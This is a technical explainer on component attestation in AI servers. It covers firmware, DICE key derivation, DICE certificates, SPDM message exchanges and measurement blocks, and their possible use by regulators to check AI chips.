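# Component attestation in server platforms: SPDM, DICE and Caliptra, and their use in AI chip governance

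## Server components, their firmware and what attestation is

In attestation, a computing device sends another party signed evidence of its identity and of the firmware it started. The other party checks that evidence against certificates and expected values it already trusts. Data-centre operators use attestation to find tampered or counterfeit parts in their machines. People who work on AI chip governance have proposed that governments also use it to check chips that somebody else owns. Three families of open standards, DICE, SPDM and Caliptra, cover attestation of the chips inside a server.

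Firmware is the software that controls a piece of hardware at the lowest level. According to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, almost every electronic device contains some firmware, stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. An intruder who changes the firmware can therefore keep access to the device even after the disk is wiped and a new operating system is installed.

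### The parts of an AI server that run firmware

The DGX B200, a server NVIDIA sells for training and running AI models, is a convenient example. The table combines NVIDIA's published hardware description with the firmware versions listed in the *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*. PCIe is the standard high-speed link between chips in a server.

| Part | What it does | In the DGX B200 |
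|---|---|---|
| CPU | Runs the operating system and hands work to the GPUs. | Two Intel Xeon processors, with a system BIOS that starts them |
| GPU | Does the arithmetic of training and running models. | Eight B200 chips |
| GPU switch | Carries data between the GPUs in the same server. | Two NVSwitch chips |
| Network card | Connects the server to the rest of the cluster. | Eight ConnectX-7 cards |
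| Data processing unit (DPU) | Handles storage and management traffic on processors of its own. | Two BlueField-3 cards |
| PCIe switch | Lets several devices share a path to a CPU. | Two Broadcom chips |
| Retimer | Receives a weakened high-speed signal and sends out a clean copy. | Astera Labs chips on both trays |
| SSD controller | Decides where a drive stores data and often encrypts it. | One in each of ten drives |
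| Programmable logic (CPLD, FPGA) | Switches power and reset lines in the right order and connects chips that would not otherwise fit together. | On the motherboard, the midplane and the GPU tray |
| BMC | Powers, monitors and updates the other parts through its own network port. | One for the server, and a second management controller on the GPU tray |

The power supplies also run firmware, as does the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds keys and boot records for the main processor. The firmware list includes eight companies besides NVIDIA, some of them probably alternative suppliers for the same slot. This matters for checking the whole machine because, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), a server contains many independent computers, often from different suppliers, each with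 its own root of trust and its own verification infrastructure. A statement that a server passed attestation is therefore incomplete without a list of the components that took part.

Some of these parts can do more damage than others. The guide *Platform Firmware Resiliency* separates firmware that only gets a device working, as in a network card or an SSD, from firmware that may take part in starting the system, and puts the BMC and programmable logic in the second group. The BMC has the widest reach. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, an administrator who has the BMC's address, a user name and a password can use it to update the other parts without involving the operating system. The BMC is also the only part still available when fewer than three of the DGX B200's six power supplies are working.

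The parts list varies by model. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, which covers a newer server, lists no retimers. NVIDIA says that this server's ConnectX-8 network cards connect directly to the GPUs and that its BMC sits on a replaceable module. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) list PCIe switching as one of the card's uses, so a network card may now do a job that a separate chip used to do.

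### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a value that looks unrelated to the original, and if the hash function is sound, there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same value. The hash of a firmware image can therefore be used to identify that image. In attestation, a measurement is such a hash or another recorded value that describes firmware or configuration.

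A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A certificate is a signed statement of who holds a given public key. Certificates form a chain. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the device's key, so a verifier that trusts the root key can check each certificate down to the device's.

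A serial number would be a poor substitute for a signed message. The Trusted Computing Group points out that on many devices the serial number is just a number in flash memory, which an attacker can change or copy. An attacker can also record a signed message and send it again later. To guard against this, the verifier generates a nonce, a large random number for a single exchange, and the device has to include it in what it signs. A replayed message contains an old nonce, so the verifier can reject it.

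When a chip powers up, its first code measures the next stage of firmware by hashing it before running it. That stage does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the full firmware. No earlier code can check the first code, called the root of trust, so the verifier has to assume that it works. Ideally the root of trust does one small job, but the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that in many processors, microcode has to load and the memory controller has to start before any measurement is possible, so those steps are part of the root of trust too. If manufacturers fix this code permanently in the chip, they cannot repair flaws found later. If they allow updates, the security of the root depends on the hardware and keys that control those updates.

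### Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next stage and refuses to start it if the check fails. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, records the hash where later code cannot alter it, and then starts the next stage regardless of the hash's value. A chip can do both. In OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, a specification for an open firmware stack that runs on a server's root-of-trust hardware, the first code to run authenticates and measures the bootloader.

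Suppose a manufacturer signs release 3 of its firmware, discovers a flaw, and signs release 4. Secure boot accepts both unless the chip also blocks old releases. A verifier that reads the measurements can tell the two apart, but by then release 3 is already running. Secure boot also depends on which keys the machine accepts, and these can change. According to NVIDIA, the July 2026 firmware for the DGX B200 updated the Secure Boot keys in the system BIOS to include a newer Microsoft key.

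For a remote party, the larger difference is that secure boot alone produces no evidence. Over a network, a machine that rejects unsigned firmware can look the same as one whose owner has bypassed the check. A signed measurement gives the remote party evidence to examine.

### One exchange and four questions

The usual names for the parties in attestation come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the device that produces the evidence, and the verifier appraises it. An endorser vouches for the device and its keys, and a reference value provider publishes the measurements of correct firmware. The manufacturer usually fills both of these roles. The relying party acts on the verifier's result.

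One company can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, publishes reference values for them, runs a service that reports whether a certificate is still valid, and offers a remote service that does the verifier's work. A customer who uses all of these relies on NVIDIA at every step.

Suppose a cloud customer wants to send confidential data to a GPU whose firmware somebody has altered. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh nonce, and the GPU returns its certificate chain, a measurement of the firmware, and a signature over the measurement and the nonce. The chain leads to the manufacturer's root, the signature is valid and the nonce matches. But the measurement begins a09e, and the manufacturer's reference value for that firmware release begins 7c41 (both values are invented). The verifier reports the mismatch, and the customer, who is the relying party, does not send the data. The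 altered firmware cannot pass the check by reporting the 7c41 value, provided that code which ran earlier took the measurement and either signed it or stored it where the altered firmware cannot change it.

A mismatch does not prove sabotage, of course. The GPU may be running a new release whose reference value has not reached the verifier yet. And had the values matched, the verifier would still have to keep four questions apart:

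1. Is this a genuine part?
2. Which firmware did it start?
3. Is it the part I meant to ask?
4. Is it still in that state?

The certificate chain is evidence that the device is genuine, as long as the manufacturer's signing keys and the device's own key stay secret. Comparing the measurements with reference values identifies the firmware that started. The Trusted Computing Group adds that, for any form of attestation, the relying party also has to know that the evidence came from the machine in question during its current boot cycle.

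A valid signature over a fresh nonce shows that a device with access to the private key produced an answer just now. To conclude that the device sits in the fourth slot of a particular server, the verifier must already know which key belongs in that slot or have other evidence that links the two. Without that link, one genuine GPU can answer for another and pass every cryptographic check, which is called a substitution attack.

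The nonce also does not guarantee that the measurement is recent. If a GPU measured its firmware at start-up three weeks ago, a signature made this morning still describes the firmware as it was then. An intruder could since have exploited a flaw in the running firmware without changing the boot record. Even routine maintenance can make the stored firmware differ from the running firmware. According to NVIDIA, an update on the DGX B200 takes effect only after a reset, and for some parts only after someone cuts and restores the mains power. Until then, a check of the stored image describes code that the part is not running.

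### Whose machine is it?

The owner of a data centre attests its own machines to detect tampering by others, such as an intruder who has reached a BMC or a dishonest employee at a supplier. The owner is well placed to do this because it knows what it bought, can record each device's key at installation, controls the network that carries the challenges, and can send a technician to look inside a suspicious machine. If a part does not answer, the owner takes it out of service.

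A regulator checking the same machines, for example to learn whether exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be, has to treat the owner as a possible adversary. The owner holds the BMC password, decides which firmware to install, and can open the case. Every message between the regulator and the chip passes through the owner's equipment, so the owner can redirect a challenge to a different genuine chip. The owner can also decline to answer, and the regulator learns very little from a refusal unless it carries a legal or technical penalty.

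People who write attestation standards have already considered hostile owners. Birkholz and colleagues describe a use case in which a manufacturer ships devices containing a machine-learning model and wants to hide the model from attackers, potentially including the customer. The manufacturer releases the model or the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. A regulator has nothing similar to withhold from a chip that already works, unless the chip is designed to depend on renewed permission.

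Some assumptions behind attestation are also harder to accept when the adversary is the hardware's owner instead of a remote intruder. OpenPRoT lists several, including that the first code has no vulnerabilities and that nobody can extract the secrets stored in the chip's fuses. The assumption about the fuses seems reasonable to me against a remote intruder, but only to the extent that the hardware offers no remote path to them. It needs separate evidence if the adversary is an owner with a laboratory and many identical chips to practise on.

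For servers with many parts, Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, in which a lead attester collects the other parts' evidence, adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole, and passes everything to the verifier. OpenPRoT can also appraise the other parts itself, which suits a data centre without an outside connection. But a regulator who receives only the result of this local appraisal has to trust a verifier that runs on a board the owner controls. A regulator who receives each part's own signed evidence can check more, but still has to rely on the lead attester for whether the parts share one chassis.

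### How DICE, SPDM and Caliptra fit together

At start-up, DICE derives keys inside the chip from a device secret and the firmware, and produces certificates that record the measurements. SPDM is the protocol another party uses to request those certificates and measurements and to supply the nonce. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that designers build into their own data-centre chips, so that each company does not have to design its own.

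The message protocol can be separated from the way keys are derived and certified. OpenPRoT, for example, uses SPDM for its messages but leaves key derivation and the structure of the certificate chain to the underlying hardware. A buyer who reads "supports SPDM" on a data sheet therefore learns how to request evidence from the chip, but little about how well the chip protects the key that signs that evidence.

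No single kind of evidence can settle whether attestation works. A specification defines what a conforming part must do, but only a survey of products can establish whether the retimer in a given rack does it. Formal proofs that assume private keys stay private can rule out whole classes of attack on the SPDM messages. Code audits and laboratory attacks test whether the chips keep those keys private, and cases of leaked signing keys show what can go wrong at the companies that issue the certificates. Field data on counterfeit chips are less relevant to the protocol, but they indicate how often buyers encounter counterfeits.

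## The DICE specifications: an identity derived from a secret and the firmware

DICE derives a chip's keys from its unique device secret (UDS) and a measurement of the firmware it starts, so changing either one changes the keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the hardware rules for designers of programmable components who have no TPM to work with.

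Companion documents cover certificates and evidence. The group published version 1.0 of its *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) and version 1.1 of its *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024). On 23 July 2026 it released new drafts of both for public review, with a warning against designing products from them.

DICE is closely tied to Microsoft's RIoT (Robust, Resilient, Recoverable IoT), an architecture for small devices that communicate with applications on the Azure cloud. Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security* describes RIoT as an implementation of DICE, but that description doesn't establish which came first.

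### From reset to the first secret

After every reset, the chip goes through four steps before ordinary firmware runs:

1. DICE hashes the first firmware that is due to start. It can include hardware state and configuration in the measurement.
2. It reads the UDS and combines it with the measurement in a one-way function. The result is the CDI.
3. It blocks access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies left in memory.
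4. It hands the CDI to the firmware it measured and starts that firmware.

The Trusted Computing Group now calls the firmware in step 1 the First Measured Code. Earlier versions of the specifications called it the First Mutable Code, which wrongly implied that it had to be changeable, when in some chips it sits in read-only memory.

One formula for step 2 is:

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first firmware))

Here H is a hash function and HMAC is a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the key, in this case the UDS. Someone who learns the CDI and the firmware's hash still cannot work out the UDS. The Trusted Computing Group also allows a plain hash of the UDS and the firmware's hash joined together, but with the same hash function this gives only about half as many bits of security. Manufacturers may choose either method because no outside party repeats the calculation. The length of the UDS limits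 the strength of every key derived from it.

Step 3 needs hardware support. A designer can, for example, put the UDS in memory that allows only one read per reset, or run DICE on a separate coprocessor that has sole access to the secret. An engineer with access to a debug port can often read a chip's memory, so when debugging is on, any attempt to read the UDS has to fail or return an unrelated value such as all zeros. This applies even to reads by DICE itself, so a chip in debug mode cannot produce its normal keys.

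### How each layer certifies the next

DICE calls the successive stages of firmware layers, and the first measured code is layer 0. Each layer repeats the calculation for the one after it, with its own CDI in place of the UDS. If Mₙ stands for the measurement of layer n, then:

CDI₀ = KDF(UDS, M₀)

CDIₙ₊₁ = KDF(CDIₙ, Mₙ₊₁)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that turns one secret into another. The hardware requirements leave many details open. The *Open Profile for DICE* from Pigweed, Google's open-source project for embedded software, fills them in. In that profile, M covers the hash of the code, the configuration, the keys that secure boot accepts, a byte for the operating mode (such as normal or debug) and an optional hidden value that does not appear in any certificate.

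Each layer also makes a key pair for the next layer, because a secret alone proves nothing to an outsider. Layer n computes CDIₙ₊₁ and derives the key pair from it. It then uses its own private key to sign a certificate that contains the new public key and the measurement of layer n+1. Layer n must destroy or lock away CDIₙ before it starts layer n+1. Pigweed goes further and forbids layer n from offering any service that uses CDIₙ on behalf of the next layer.

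The chain begins with a key pair that the hardware derives directly from the UDS. The manufacturer certifies the public key. DICE signs layer 0's certificate with the private key, then destroys its copy before layer 0 runs.

### A one-byte change in layer 1

In this example, a chip has three layers: a bootloader (layer 0), the main firmware (layer 1) and an application (layer 2). Someone changes one byte of the main firmware. The table gives the first four digits of each value, all invented.

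| Item | Before | After | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS, its key pair and the manufacturer's certificate | 5e1d | 5e1d | None of them depends on firmware |
| Measurement of layer 0 | 31c8 | 31c8 | Same code |
| CDI₀, its key pair and certificate | b7f2 | b7f2 | Same inputs |
| Measurement of layer 1 | 90ad | 4e66 | One byte differs |
| CDI₁ and its key pair | c05b | 18d9 | New measurement |
| Certificate for layer 1 | Lists 90ad | Lists 4e66 and a new public key | Layer 0's unchanged key signs it |
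| Measurement of layer 2 | 2f73 | 2f73 | Same code |
| CDI₂ and its key pair | e94a | 7730 | CDI₁ is an input |
| Certificate for layer 2 | Lists 2f73 | Lists 2f73 and a new public key | Layer 1's new key signs it |

The altered firmware cannot pass as the original because it cannot compute the old CDI₁. That computation requires CDI₀, which layer 0 destroyed before handing over control. The chain of signatures is still valid up to the manufacturer, but the value 4e66 in layer 1's certificate reveals the change.

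The altered layer 1 holds the key that signs layer 2's certificate, so it could also replace layer 2 and still write 2f73 in that certificate. For this reason, the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), one of the July drafts, makes trust in each layer depend on all the layers before it. A verifier has to check the layers in order from the bottom, and if it rejects layer 1, it can't rely on what the certificate says about layer 2.

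A legitimate security patch changes the keys just as tampering does. As Electronic Design notes, an update to one layer produces new secrets for every later layer, even those whose code stayed the same. A party that wants to recognise a chip over several years should therefore record the key that the manufacturer certified, since layer 2's key will change with the next release. If the certified key is derived from CDI₀ instead of the UDS, however, any change to layer 0 replaces it with a key that the manufacturer's certificate doesn't cover.

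If an encryption key changed in this way, the data it protects would be lost at every update. Pigweed avoids this with a second secret, the sealing CDI, which is derived without the code hash or the configuration. It stays the same after the one-byte change, so the updated firmware can still decrypt its files. Firmware altered by an intruder could decrypt them too, so sealing works well only with secure boot.

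Some products do not recompute their key pairs at every start. The US government standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, requires keys to come from an approved random generator, which may not give the same output twice. According to the Trusted Computing Group, such a device can generate a key pair once and store it encrypted under a key that depends on the CDI. If layer 1 changes, the chip can no longer decrypt the stored key.

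### Manufacturer's identity, owner's identity and alias keys

The names for a device's long-term identities come from IEEE standard 802.1AR. The initial device identity (IDevID) is a key that the manufacturer binds to the device and certifies during production. The local device identity (LDevID) is a key that the owner certifies, usually after delivery. Each certificate comes from a certificate authority (CA), a party that signs certificates for others. In DICE, a layer inside the chip can act as a CA for the next layer, and the specifications call such a layer an embedded CA.

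The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), the other July 2026 draft, sets rules for four kinds of certificate.

| Certificate | Who issues it | What the key does |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The manufacturer, or an embedded CA that the manufacturer certified | Proves the identity the device left the factory with |
| LDevID | The owner, or an embedded CA that the owner certified | Proves an identity within the owner's network |
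| Embedded CA | An outside CA or an earlier layer | Signs certificates for other keys on the same device |
| Attestation | An outside CA or an earlier layer | Signs evidence about the device |

Certificates from an embedded CA are also called alias certificates, and the key at the end of such a chain is the alias key. In Pigweed's profile, the keys derived from CDIs sign only certificates, so layer 2 would create and certify another key, the alias key, to answer a verifier's challenges.

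Under the draft, the name in an IDevID certificate can describe a whole class of devices. Thousands of chips may share it, so a verifier has to tell individual chips apart by public key. The certificates also may never expire, because most chips have no secure clock and can set the end date to the last second of the year 9999. A verifier therefore has to check for revocations, which must come from outside the chip because the draft does not allow an embedded CA to sign revocation lists.

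OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, from a project that designs an open-source root-of-trust chip, shows how the two identities work together. The chip's maker certifies a key called the Creator Identity, which certifies a second key, the Owner Identity. The chip generates a new Owner Identity when its ownership changes, and the new owner can have its own CA endorse that key. The owner can then check its chips without asking the maker. A regulator who regards the owner as a possible adversary needs the certificate chain that ends at the chip's maker, because the owner's endorsement has little value to that regulator.

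That chain can also break if an owner updates the chip's second boot stage in the field, which, according to OpenTitan, may invalidate the Creator Identity and its certificate. Unless a shared registry of devices exists, the next buyer has to trust whatever certificate the seller provides. An inspector examining second-hand chips would have the same problem.

### At the factory

The manufacturer has to give each chip a UDS unrelated to any other chip's, certify the matching public key, and keep no copy of the secret. Pigweed describes three ways to do this.

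- **Pre-generation.** A secure facility generates the UDS and its certificate in advance, and the production line writes the UDS into the chip and destroys the source copy. The factory needs no CA of its own.
- **Factory CA.** The chip combines a random value of its own with one that the factory supplies, each of at least 256 bits, and derives the UDS from the two. It outputs only the public key, and a CA at the factory certifies it.
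- **Certification on demand.** The chip makes its UDS in the same way, but the manufacturer stores only a hash of the public key. An online CA issues the certificate later, after the manufacturer confirms that the hash is on its list.

With pre-generation, the chip's secret exists outside the chip for a time, and buyers have to trust that nobody recorded it. A dishonest employee who recorded the factory's random value under the other two methods would still lack the half that comes from the chip. OpenTitan notes that a dedicated appliance can produce high-quality secrets much faster than the chip can, which is one reason to generate them outside the chip anyway.

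A factory can also forget to provision the UDS. In Pigweed's profile, a chip without a UDS uses all zeros in its place, and the production test checks that the chip's CDIs can't be reproduced from that value. Without the test, chips could ship with keys that anyone can calculate.

Anyone with a copy of a chip's UDS can repeat the derivation on an ordinary computer. The certificates list the firmware measurements they need, although a secret hidden input would be an obstacle. They can derive the keys for every firmware release, including future ones, and signatures made with those keys chain to a genuine certificate. A firmware update cannot fix this, because the new keys would come from the same UDS. The manufacturer has to revoke the chip's certificate, and if the hardware cannot accept a new UDS, the chip can never prove its identity again.

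Two chips with the same UDS and the same firmware have the same keys, so one in a declared data centre could answer attestation requests in place of the other, which is somewhere else. Someone who steals the CA's signing key can certify new keys without copying any chip.

### What the keys prove, and on what assumptions

If the cryptography is sound and each layer protects its CDI, a signature from layer 2's key is strong evidence that this chip started with exactly this sequence of firmware. This conclusion also depends on a sound first stage, a secret UDS and an honest factory. A verifier cannot test these assumptions from the certificate chain.

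The first stage, DICE itself, is the hardest for outsiders to check. The Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to update DICE on complex chips where they may need to, such as CPUs and baseboard management controllers. DICE does not measure its own code, so such an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged. If a manufacturer installed a weakened version, by mistake or under pressure, the measurements would not show it.

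A flaw in layer 0 does less lasting damage. If the flaw exposes CDI₀, whoever obtains it can impersonate the chip. Correcting the code changes the measurement and so produces a new CDI₀. An attacker can still use the leaked value to impersonate the chip running its old firmware, so verifiers also have to reject the old release, for example by its SVN.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, can reduce the risk in these early stages. In slides from 2024, Mihalcea describes a verified DICE implementation, published in 2021 as DICE*, that ran as fast as an unverified one. Such a proof covers only the code, so it cannot establish whether a factory kept a list of secrets. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges in its 2026 draft that some trust has to come from design reviews, factory audits and physical security.

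### The TCB information extension

A certificate has room for extra fields, called extensions. DICE uses one of them, DiceTcbInfo, to describe the layer that holds the certified key. The 2026 draft defines these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| vendor, model | The company and product name that go with the measurement |
| layer, index | The DICE layer, and a number that separates several parts of the same type |
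| type | A machine-readable description of the measurement |
| version, svn | The firmware's revision and its SVN |
| fwids | One or more firmware hashes, each with the hash algorithm that produced it |
| flags, flagsMask | Operating states such as debug or recovery, and which of these bits carry meaning |
| vendorInfo | State that only the vendor defines |
| integrityRegisters | Named groups of hashes, such as start-up events or updates made while running |

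The layer below writes this information. In the example, layer 0 puts 4e66 in the fwids field and signs the certificate when it starts layer 1. It also chooses the vendor and model names, so these labels don't prove who made the part.

A verifier checks the signatures from the manufacturer's root downwards, then reads the extensions in boot order. For each layer, it searches a database of reference values, either by hash or by a combination such as vendor, model and version. In the example, it finds 31c8 for layer 0 and accepts it. For layer 1, it finds 4e66 instead of the reference value 90ad, so it stops trusting what follows.

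Most of the flags indicate a problem when set to one. A zero in the debug position, for example, means that debugging is off, provided that the mask marks the position as meaningful. If the mask excludes it, the state is unknown. If the certificate has flags but no mask, the verifier has to treat every bit as meaningful, so a careless implementation that leaves all its flags at zero indicates that none of these problems exist. One flag, notRuntimeMeasured, means that the firmware is not measured again after it loads into memory.

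Every field in DiceTcbInfo is optional, and the whole extension may be missing if the device conveys the information in another way. But the Trusted Computing Group requires the evidence to include every value that influences the CDI, except values that are physically unchangeable, so a firmware change that alters the keys should always be visible to the verifier. A certificate can still conform without indicating whether debugging is on, if that setting does not affect the derivation.

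The same structure can be used for revocation. A revocation list normally identifies each certificate by serial number. An entry can instead contain TCB information, and the verifier then rejects every certificate that matches it. One entry with the hash of a flawed firmware release could revoke the certificates of all the chips that run it.

The most notable changes in the drafts mostly concern data handling. The attestation draft adds a flag bit whose only purpose is to keep the flags field at a fixed length. The certificate draft includes a request to add types for DICE certificates to the internet's registry of data formats, so that receiving software can pass the certificates to a program that can interpret the evidence inside.

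### The DICE Protection Environment

In basic DICE, every layer holds its own CDI and does its own cryptography. A CDI lasts as long as the firmware release it represents, and a bug or a stray copy of memory can expose it. The DICE Protection Environment (DPE) moves this work into one isolated service. According to the January 2024 review draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment*, the DPE keeps the CDIs and private keys, while the surrounding firmware sends it commands and receives a context handle, a reference to the firmware's own entry in the DPE. Each handle works only once and in one session, so a stolen handle is much less useful to an attacker than a stolen CDI.

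In Trusted Firmware-M's *DICE Protection Environment* (DPE), an implementation for Arm microcontrollers, a boot stage sends the DeriveContext command with the next component's code hash, configuration and operating mode. When the layer is complete, the DPE computes the CDIs, derives a key pair, and signs the new certificate with the previous layer's key. Later, the CertifyKey command produces the last certificate in the chain. The software that requests this certificate never receives a CDI.

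The DPE still needs sound firmware. It gets the code hash from the boot stage, so a compromised boot stage can supply a false one. An intruder who controls a component may also be able to request signatures in its name without stealing the key. Mihalcea suggested in 2024 that formal modelling could help find problems in the DPE while the standard was still in progress.

Server chips already use the design. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification secures sensitive information while enhancing device performance*, Caliptra uses the DPE specification to derive identities for other parts of the same chip. In December 2025 the group added the *TCG DPE CRB Specification Version 1.00* (2025), which defines a hardware interface for sending DPE commands. The manufacturer chooses how strong the isolation is. The Trusted Computing Group accepts anything from a separate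 security chip to an ordinary operating-system kernel, and these offer very different protection against an owner who can install a modified kernel.

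## The SPDM specification: how a component proves its identity and reports its firmware

DICE gives a chip a signing key and certificates that describe its firmware, but it does not define how another part of the server requests the certificates. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) from DMTF, an association of hardware companies, defines the messages for these requests.

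In an SPDM exchange, a requester sends queries to a responder, which replies. In a server, the requester can be the BMC, the system firmware or the operating system. The responder is a component such as a GPU, a network card or a drive.

### One exchange, message by message

| Step | Request and response | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET_VERSION, VERSION | The SPDM versions that the component supports |
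| 2 | GET_CAPABILITIES, CAPABILITIES | The optional functions on each side, such as signed measurements |
| 3 | NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, ALGORITHMS | The hash and signature algorithms, which the component picks from the requester's list |
| 4 | GET_DIGESTS, DIGESTS | A hash of each certificate chain that the component stores |
| 5 | GET_CERTIFICATE, CERTIFICATE | The certificate chain itself |
| 6 | CHALLENGE, CHALLENGE_AUTH | A signature that proves the component holds the private key |
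| 7 | GET_MEASUREMENTS, MEASUREMENTS | The component's measurements, usually with a signature |

The hashes in step 4 save time. If the requester has already checked a chain with the same hash, it can skip step 5.

Certificate chains are public, so a counterfeit part could copy one from a genuine part. In step 6 the component therefore has to use the private key that matches the certificate to sign the requester's nonce, which rules out a replayed answer. The component also adds its own random number to the signed data, so the requester can't choose exactly what the key signs.

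Neither side signs anything in steps 1 to 3, but the signature in step 6 lets the requester detect tampering with those earlier messages. Both sides keep a transcript, an exact record of the messages so far, and in step 6 the component signs a hash of its transcript. Suppose a malicious chip on the wires between the two deletes the strongest algorithms from the requester's list, so the component picks a weak one. The component's transcript then contains the shortened list and the requester's contains the full one, so the signature check fails. This protection works as long as the attacker can't forge a signature with the weak algorithm during the exchange.

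Step 7 has its own fresh nonce and signature. The requester can fetch measurements one at a time and ask for a signature only with the last, because that signature also covers the earlier answers. The requester can also ask for measurements before the challenge. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) reports that DMTF discourages this order because the measurement request clears the transcript that the challenge relies on.

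A remote regulator or cloud customer cannot directly access the server's internal buses, so something inside the server has to act as requester for them. If that requester uses the outsider's nonce and forwards the certificates, transcript and signature, the outsider can repeat the whole check. Lukas (2026) described proposed Linux code that would pass each signature and its accompanying data from the kernel to other programs.

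A BMC can instead publish only its own verdict, which an outsider has to take on trust. *[RFC] SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing* (Beihl, 2026) describes running the exchange on an emulated BMC that reported the outcome through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. In one of the 14 scenarios, the BMC rejected a component with the wrong key.

### Certificate slots

A component has up to eight certificate slots, numbered 0 to 7, and each can hold one chain. Slot 0 normally holds the manufacturer's chain, and the owner or a tenant can use the others. The requester specifies the slot in its challenge.

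DMTF defines three models for these chains. In the device certificate model, the manufacturer's chain ends at a key that stays the same across firmware updates. In the alias certificate model, which suits DICE, the chip itself issues the last certificates, so the hash in step 4 usually changes after an update and the requester has to fetch the chain again. The generic model covers chains that need not identify the hardware, so a verifier that needs to identify the chip should check which model a slot uses.

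### Measurement blocks

The answer in step 7 consists of measurement blocks. Each block has an index, a code for its format, a length and the measurement itself. In DMTF's own format, the measurement starts with a type and then gives either a hash or a raw value. The main types are:

| Type | What it describes | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable ROM | Boot code fixed in the chip | Hash |
| Mutable firmware | Code that an update can replace | Hash |
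| Hardware configuration | Settings in pins or fuses | Hash or raw value |
| Firmware configuration | Settings and policies that the firmware follows | Hash or raw value |
| Device mode | Normal operation, recovery and so on, and whether debugging is active | Raw value |
| Firmware version | The manufacturer's release number | Raw value |
| Security version number | The release's SVN | Raw value |

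Here is the start of a block for mutable firmware, with an invented hash:

`02 01 33 00 01 30 00 58 e2 …`

The index is 02, and 01 stands for DMTF's format. The bytes 33 00, low byte first, mean that 51 bytes follow. The next 01 means the value is a hash of mutable firmware, 30 00 means the hash is 48 bytes long, and the hash begins 58e2.

A verifier would decode all the blocks from a network card into something like this (the values are again invented):

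| Index | Type | Reported | Expected | Verifier's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immutable ROM | 3ad9 | 3ad9 | The boot code matches. |
| 2 | Mutable firmware | 58e2 | 58e2 | The card started the published release. |
| 3 | Firmware configuration | 91c0 | d47b | Some setting differs, and the hash doesn't reveal which one. |
| 4 | Device mode | Normal, debugging off | Normal, debugging off | Accepted. |
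| 5 | Firmware version | 28.4 | 28.4 | Consistent with index 2. |
| 6 | SVN | 3 | At least 3 | Accepted. |

The mismatch at index 3 could come from an intruder or from an administrator who switched on a legitimate feature. If the manufacturer reported the settings as a raw value, the verifier could tell the two apart. The record also reflects the component's state only at the time of measurement.

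DMTF defines other measurement types for more complicated devices. A manifest lists many items in one block. A hash-extended measurement summarises a series of events by hashing each new entry together with the previous result. Since version 1.3, the requester can fetch the log of entries and recompute the final value.

### Secure sessions and mutual authentication

According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), every feature of SPDM serves device attestation and authentication, secure communication, or both. For secure communication, the two sides set up a session with its own keys.

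In KEY_EXCHANGE, each side generates a temporary key pair and sends the other its public key. Each then combines its own private key with the public key it received, and both arrive at the same secret. The component signs the transcript with its certified key, which stops a chip on the wires between them from setting up a separate session with each side. The FINISH messages then confirm that both sides derived the same keys. A session can encrypt and authenticate its messages, or only authenticate them. Either side can replace the session keys later, and regular heartbeat messages can keep an idle session open.

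In pre-shared key mode, both sides already hold the same secret and need no certificates, which suits small chips that can't do public-key cryptography quickly. This mode provides little evidence to outsiders, because anyone who holds the secret can impersonate either side. Researchers who formally analysed SPDM also found a flaw involving this mode.

The component may also need to verify the requester's identity. Since the component is the responder and can't send requests, an older method puts its requests inside its responses. DMTF has deprecated this method, and since version 1.2 it has advised the two sides to authenticate each other while they set up a session. In December 2025 it added an authorization specification, which, according to DMTF (2025), lets a device verify that a requester has permission before giving it access to a protected function.

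### The buses that carry SPDM

SPDM works over many kinds of connection. *Rust SPDM in the Kernel* (Francis, 2026) lists PCIe, the slower management buses SMBus and I3C, the storage interfaces ATA, SCSI and NVMe, and TCP network connections. On PCIe, the requester writes messages to a mailbox in the device's configuration space. On the management buses, SPDM travels inside MCTP, a protocol for messages between management controllers and components. DMTF's storage rules from May 2025 allow another device, such as a host bus adapter, to sit between the requester and the drive.

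The signatures don't cover the path that a message took, so SPDM on its own does not rule out a substitution attack.

### Two experiments on cost and refusal

Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) reported the oldest of these performance results in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*. They built a virtual random-number generator that supported SPDM 1.1, wrote a Linux driver for it, and ran both in the QEMU emulator with DMTF's reference code. They repeated each step 100 times with mutual authentication on.

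For the requester, fetching and checking the certificates took longest, at 17.4 milliseconds. A key exchange took it 13.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.0 using a pre-shared key. The component's time fell by a larger proportion, from 10.1 milliseconds to about 0.05. Retrieving five signed measurements took the requester 7.9 milliseconds in a single request and 9.0 when it requested them one by one.

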